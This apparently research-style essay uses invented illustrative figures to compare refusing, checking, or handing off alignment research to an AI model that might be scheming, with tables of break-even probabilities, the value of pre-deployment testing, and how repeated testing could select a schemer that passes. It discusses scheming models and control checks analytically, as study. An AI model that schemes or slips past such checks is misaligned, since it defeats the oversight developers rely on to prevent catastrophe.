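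### Three policies compared

Nobody appears to have published estimates of g and h for a real model, so the figures below are invented to show how the comparison works.

Suppose that refusal leaves a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under checked use, an honest model lowers this by 6 points to 24 per cent, and a schemer raises it by 4 points to 34 per cent. After a handoff, an honest model lowers it by 10 points to 20 per cent, and a schemer raises it by 60 points to 90 per cent. With p written as a fraction, the expected risks in per cent are

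checked use: (1 − p) × 24 + p × 34 = 24 + 10p

handoff: (1 − p) × 20 + p × 90 = 20 + 70p

Handoff and checked use carry equal risk when 20 + 70p = 24 + 10p, so p is about 7 per cent. Checked use and refusal carry equal risk when 24 + 10p = 30, so p is 60 per cent. Handoff therefore carries the least risk below about 7 per cent, checked use from there to 60 per cent, and refusal above 60 per cent.

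| Probability of scheming | Refusal | Checked use | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 24.2% | 21.4% |
| 5% | 30% | 24.5% | 23.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% | 27% |
| 25% | 30% | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 30% | 30% | 62% |
| 80% | 30% | 32% | 76% |

Handoff is also better than refusal when the probability of scheming is below 10/(10 + 60), or about 14 per cent. But between 7 and 14 per cent, checked use is better than both, so the developer shouldn't compare handoff with refusal alone.

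In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith estimated a 25 per cent probability of scheming in goal-directed AIs that are trained with ordinary methods and sophisticated enough to scheme. At that probability, checked use lowers the risk in the illustration by 3.5 points and handoff raises it by 7.5.

Excess caution means refusing a model's help when the probability of scheming is below the break-even probability for the best available way of using the model. Its harm is the expected risk that refusing adds. At a 2 per cent probability of scheming, refusing instead of adopting checked use adds 5.8 points of risk, and at 55 per cent it adds half a point. Whether caution is excessive depends on what the developer could have known at the time, so a developer that refuses at 2 per cent is excessively cautious even if it gets lucky and the model turns out to have been scheming.

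### Which inputs matter most?

The break-even probability is as high as 60 per cent because the illustration assumes effective control measures, which limit the risk a schemer can add to 4 percentage points. The next table uses different inputs, also invented. Each pair gives g and then h, in percentage points.

| Case | Checked use | Handoff | Handoff best below | Refusal best above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
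| Original | 6, 4 | 10, 60 | 7% | 60% |
| Research worth half as much | 3, 4 | 5, 60 | 3% | 43% |
| Worthless research | 0, 4 | 0, 60 | Never | 0% |
| Weaker checks | 6, 20 | 10, 60 | 9% | 23% |
| Longer lead | 4, 4 | 5, 70 | 1.5% | 50% |
| Shorter lead | 5, 4 | 25, 40 | 36% | 56% |

The upper boundary depends most on the value of the research. If the research is worthless, the developer gains nothing by using the model and should refuse its help at any probability of scheming above zero. If the research creates false confidence, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, g is negative and refusal is safer even when the model is certainly honest.

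Weaker checks also lower the upper boundary substantially. They make handoff slightly more attractive, since the developer gives up less protection by dropping them. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of h to g, so doubling the harm from a schemer has the same effect as halving the value of the research.

The length of the lead moves the lower boundary most. With a longer lead, refusal leaves a risk of only 20 per cent because the staff can do more of the research themselves. They can also check most of the model's work, so handoff reduces risk by just one point more than checked use does. With a short lead, refusal leaves a risk of 50 per cent, and checking takes up so much of the remaining time that checked use lowers the risk by only 5 points, while handoff lowers it by 25. A scheming model adds less risk when the risk is already high. *Decision-making in the diagnosis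 of tuberculous meningitis* describes a similar effect in medicine, where withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill.

In principle, h can also be negative. Herrmann and colleagues note that a principal can do better by delegating even to an agent that is trying to do its worst, if the agent's worst option is better than the best option she has on her own. A developer with a hopeless plan of its own and excellent checks on the model might be in that position, and would then do better using the model whatever the probability of scheming.

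Of these inputs, g may be the hardest to estimate. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model of a company that must limit both risk and delay, and notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

### What the comparison leaves out

The illustration assumes that refusal leaves a 30 per cent risk whether or not the model is scheming. But the risk is probably higher if it is, because a developer that has trained one schemer will probably train another by using much the same methods on the successor. *The threshold model revisited*, a medical paper, separately considers the similar case where the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes depend on each other.

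Suppose refusal leaves a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe if the model is scheming, and checked use of a schemer still adds 4 points. If handoff to a schemer leads to catastrophe 90 per cent of the time, as before, it now adds 40 points instead of 60. Handoff beats checked use if the probability of scheming is below 4/(4 + 36), or 10 per cent, while refusal still beats checked use only if that probability is above 60 per cent.

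If the developer's training methods have produced one honest model, they are also more likely to produce another, which leaves alignment research less to prevent. The research may therefore matter most when the developer can't trust the model that produces it. Suppose that, if the model is honest, refusal leaves a risk of only 20 per cent and the benefits of using the model fall by half, to 3 points for checked use and 5 for handoff. With both corrections, handoff is best when the probability of scheming is below 5 per cent, and refusal is best when it is above 43 per cent.

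The probability of scheming applies to all copies of a model together, not to each copy separately. If a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model with a 5 per cent probability of scheming, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of them scheme and a 5 per cent chance that they all do. The developer therefore can't count on honest copies to notice the schemers, and the estimate of h has to cover every copy failing at once. A contributor to *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* suggests creating a varied population of simulated researchers that would break in slightly different ways and could repair each other, but doesn't know whether they would succeed.

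The comparison also leaves out the fact that a catastrophe can't be undone. A developer that refuses can change its mind later, and so can one that adopts checked use, as long as the checks hold. A developer that hands over to a schemer can't, and it also loses any other chance of rescue. If being able to change course lowers risk by 2 percentage points, the risk falls to 28 per cent under refusal and to 22 + 10p per cent under checked use. Handoff is then best only if the probability of scheming is below about 3 per cent, but the boundary between checked use and refusal stays at 60 per cent. Irreversibility is therefore mainly a reason to avoid handoff, and gives little reason to prefer refusal to checked use.

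The same problem makes it hard to learn the right policy from experience. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who repeatedly chooses whether to act herself or delegate, and sees the result each time. Her choices approached the best policy over time. They add that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise, which leaves a developer dependent on its estimates.

### When is a month of testing worth the delay?

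A developer can try to improve its estimate of p before deciding whether to refuse the model's help. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a test is useful only if its result is likely to change what the doctor does.

Suppose a month of testing catches half of all schemers and never accuses an honest model, and the developer starts at 10 per cent. Without the test, its best policy is checked use, at a risk of 25 per cent. With the test, there is a 90 per cent chance that the model is honest and passes, a 5 per cent chance that it is a schemer and passes, and a 5 per cent chance that the test exposes it. A model that passes has a 5/95 chance of scheming, or about 5 per cent, which is low enough for a handoff. If the developer refuses the models it catches, the total risk is

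0.9 × 20 + 0.05 × 90 + 0.05 × 30 = 24 per cent

The test lowers the risk by 1 point, so it is worth doing if the delay adds less than that.

Suppose the model would be useful for 12 months and the developer refuses its help during the one-month test. If the model is honest, the developer loses a twelfth of its benefit, which is 0.5 points for checked use and 0.8 for handoff. The expected loss from the delay is this amount multiplied by the probability that the model is honest.

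| Probability of scheming before the test | Risk removed by the test | Risk added by the delay | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 points | 0.8 points | No |
| 5% | 1.5 points | 0.8 points | Yes |
| 15% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | No |
| 30% | 0.6 points | 0.35 points | Yes |
| 60% | 1.2 points | 0.2 points | Yes |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | No |

A month of testing is worth the delay when the probability of scheming is between about 3 and 11 per cent, or between 20 and 73 per cent. At 2 per cent, the developer would hand over to the model without testing, because a schemer is too unlikely to justify the wait. At 15 per cent, the model would be too risky for a handoff even if it passed, so the test changes the policy only if it catches a schemer. Under checked use, catching one saves only 4 points. At 80 per cent, the developer would refuse the model's help whatever the result.

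Doctors who can order one more imperfect test have a single range of this kind. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* places this range between a lower threshold, where they are undecided between ruling out the disease and testing, and an upper threshold, where they are undecided between testing and treating immediately. The developer has two ranges because it has three policies to choose from.

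Whether a month of testing lowers risk depends partly on the quality of the test and the length of the lead. If the test caught only a tenth of schemers, it would remove at most 0.4 points of risk near the boundary between handoff and checked use, less than the month's delay would add. If the lead were so short that the model would be useful for only three months, a month of testing would add 3.3 points of risk when the model is honest, which is more than this test can remove at any probability of scheming near that boundary.

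The developer can avoid most of the loss by adopting checked use while it tests. If the model is honest, the developer then loses only the difference between the two policies for a month, about 0.3 points. Testing before a handoff becomes worthwhile once the probability of scheming reaches about 1 per cent. The developer can also stop training stronger models during the test. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on how far capability rises. Pausing training removes the second danger while the pause lasts, but not the first.

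Repeating a test brings diminishing returns. Anthropic describes a cycle in which staff find a warning sign, look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Each round slightly favours models that can get past the tests. The essay suggests that a developer with many different, excellent tests could plausibly repeat this cycle thousands of times without weakening them much, but that with only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could select a schemer that passes. How deeply to investigate also depends on rivals, since extra care achieves less if they are already taking much greater risks.

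### What if people can't agree on the probability?

A disagreement about p, the probability of scheming, matters only when a boundary lies between the two estimates. Suppose one member of a laboratory's staff puts p at 1 per cent and another puts it at 25 per cent. In the original illustration, both should reject refusal, but they disagree about handoff, which is the safest policy at 1 per cent and the most dangerous at 25 per cent. The laboratory can therefore adopt checked use today and debate handoff later.

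The laboratory can narrow the dispute further by setting a separate limit for each task. Suppose running experiments with a fixed score has a g of 2 points and an h of 0.5, which gives a break-even probability of 80 per cent. Writing the successor's training code has the same g but an h of 20, so its break-even probability is 9 per cent. Both staff members should then let the model run the experiments, which leaves only the training code in dispute.

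Economic theory gives some support to limits of this kind. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study someone who can let an AI choose which patients receive a risky treatment. She doesn't know whether the AI's goal is to help or harm, so she gives some weight to the best case and the rest to the worst. If the AI may use any information, she should ignore the AI once the worst case has more than half the weight. She can do better by limiting the information it sees and fixing how many patients it may treat. In one example, she still gains a little from the AI under such limits when the worst case has a weight of 5/8.

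They also find that she should rely on the AI for some groups of patients and not others. In their example, treatment helps 44 per cent of the youngest group, 70 per cent of the middle group and 10 per cent of the oldest. As she gives more weight to the worst case, she stops relying on the AI for the oldest group first and the youngest last. This is because she already knows that few of the oldest patients would benefit, whereas her own information barely favours one choice over the other for the youngest. By analogy, a cautious laboratory should keep a model's help longest on questions its staff have little idea how to answer, provided it can limit the damage from a bad answer.

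In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) ask how to use advice from an adviser who is honest with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. To guard against the worst case, the listener should accept moderate advice as it is and treat extreme advice as only moderately strong. A laboratory following this rule might lower its estimate of a danger from 10 to 5 per cent because of a model's report, but not to 0.01 per cent.

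If the advice contains useful information, the listener can always gain from it when the adviser is more than 50 per cent likely to be honest. For a question with many possible answers, a much lower probability can be enough. Suppose an experiment has failed for one of ten equally likely reasons, and the adviser knows which. If he is honest 20 per cent of the time and otherwise names a wrong reason, his answer is right 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a random guess. But these results cover only advice that a person decides whether to follow. A model that also has access to the laboratory's computers can do harm in other ways.

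A laboratory that can't agree on an estimate of p could choose the policy with the lowest worst-case risk. In the illustration this is refusal. If the model is scheming, the risk is 30 per cent under refusal, 34 per cent under checked use and 90 per cent under handoff. But a laboratory that chooses this way ignores what an honest model could contribute. It would refuse the model's help even if checked use could lower the risk from 30 per cent to 1 per cent with an honest model and raise it only to 31 per cent with a schemer.

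Another approach is to minimise the maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the risk of the chosen policy and the risk of the policy that would have been best. If the model is honest, refusal has a regret of 10 points, checked use 4 and handoff none. If it is scheming, refusal has none, checked use 4 and handoff 60. Checked use therefore has the smallest maximum regret, at 4 points. The laboratory can reach this result without estimating p, though it still needs estimates of g and h.

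Whichever approach it takes, a laboratory could write down its rule before the model is ready, when its staff are under less pressure to find a reason to go ahead. But they may later learn something the rule doesn't allow for. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), tests rules that fix the share of computing power for safety before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan chooses the rule with the smallest maximum regret and finds that committing early loses little, unless safety work also advances capabilities. His rules concern computing power, not whether to trust a model, so this finding only loosely supports setting a scheming threshold in advance.

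A laboratory can also make two promises that it cannot keep together. It might promise, for example, to hand over only when the probability of scheming is below 3 per cent, and never to delay by more than a year. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company that must keep its monthly risk under a ceiling needs at least 17 months of safety research, even if it devotes all its computing power to that research, and has at most 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline. A laboratory that makes both promises should therefore decide in advance which one it would break.

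### Can refusal be right when scheming is unlikely?

At a 2 per cent probability of scheming, refusal is safer only if h is more than 49 times g. Under checked use, where h is 4, that means an honest model's research would lower the risk by less than 0.08 points. Someone who favours refusal could still argue that the research is nearly worthless or misleading, but the danger of scheming adds little to that argument. Refusing handoff is easier to defend, because h is 60 and an honest model would have to lower the risk by more than 1.2 points to justify handing off the work.

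Another argument for refusal is that the estimate of 2 per cent may be wrong. Suppose the developer is 90 per cent sure of its figure but thinks that otherwise the true probability is 50 per cent. Its overall estimate should be

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 per cent

That is just high enough to rule out a handoff in the illustration, but far below the 60 per cent at which refusing the model's help becomes safer than using it with checks.

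Checked use may also gradually become a handoff, as staff get used to sound results and stop checking closely. If there is an even chance of this, an honest model leaves a risk of 22 per cent, halfway between the risks under the two policies, and a schemer leaves 62 per cent. So g is 8 and h is 32, and the break-even probability falls from 60 to 20 per cent. A developer that expects its checks to lapse should be much more reluctant to start using the model, but refusing its help would still raise risk if the probability of scheming were 2 per cent.

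The best argument for refusing a model's help at a low probability of scheming is that the refusal might influence others. Suppose a developer announces that it won't use its model because it can't show that the model is safe, and that this announcement might persuade governments to arrange a general slowdown, which would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. At a 2 per cent probability of scheming, checked use lowers the risk by 5.8 points, so refusal is at least as safe if it raises the chance of a slowdown by at least 5.8/20, or 29 percentage points. A developer could hope for that much influence if it led the field and governments were already close to acting. It would also have to stop building more capable models, because few governments would believe a warning from a company that kept its model out of safety research but went on training the successor.
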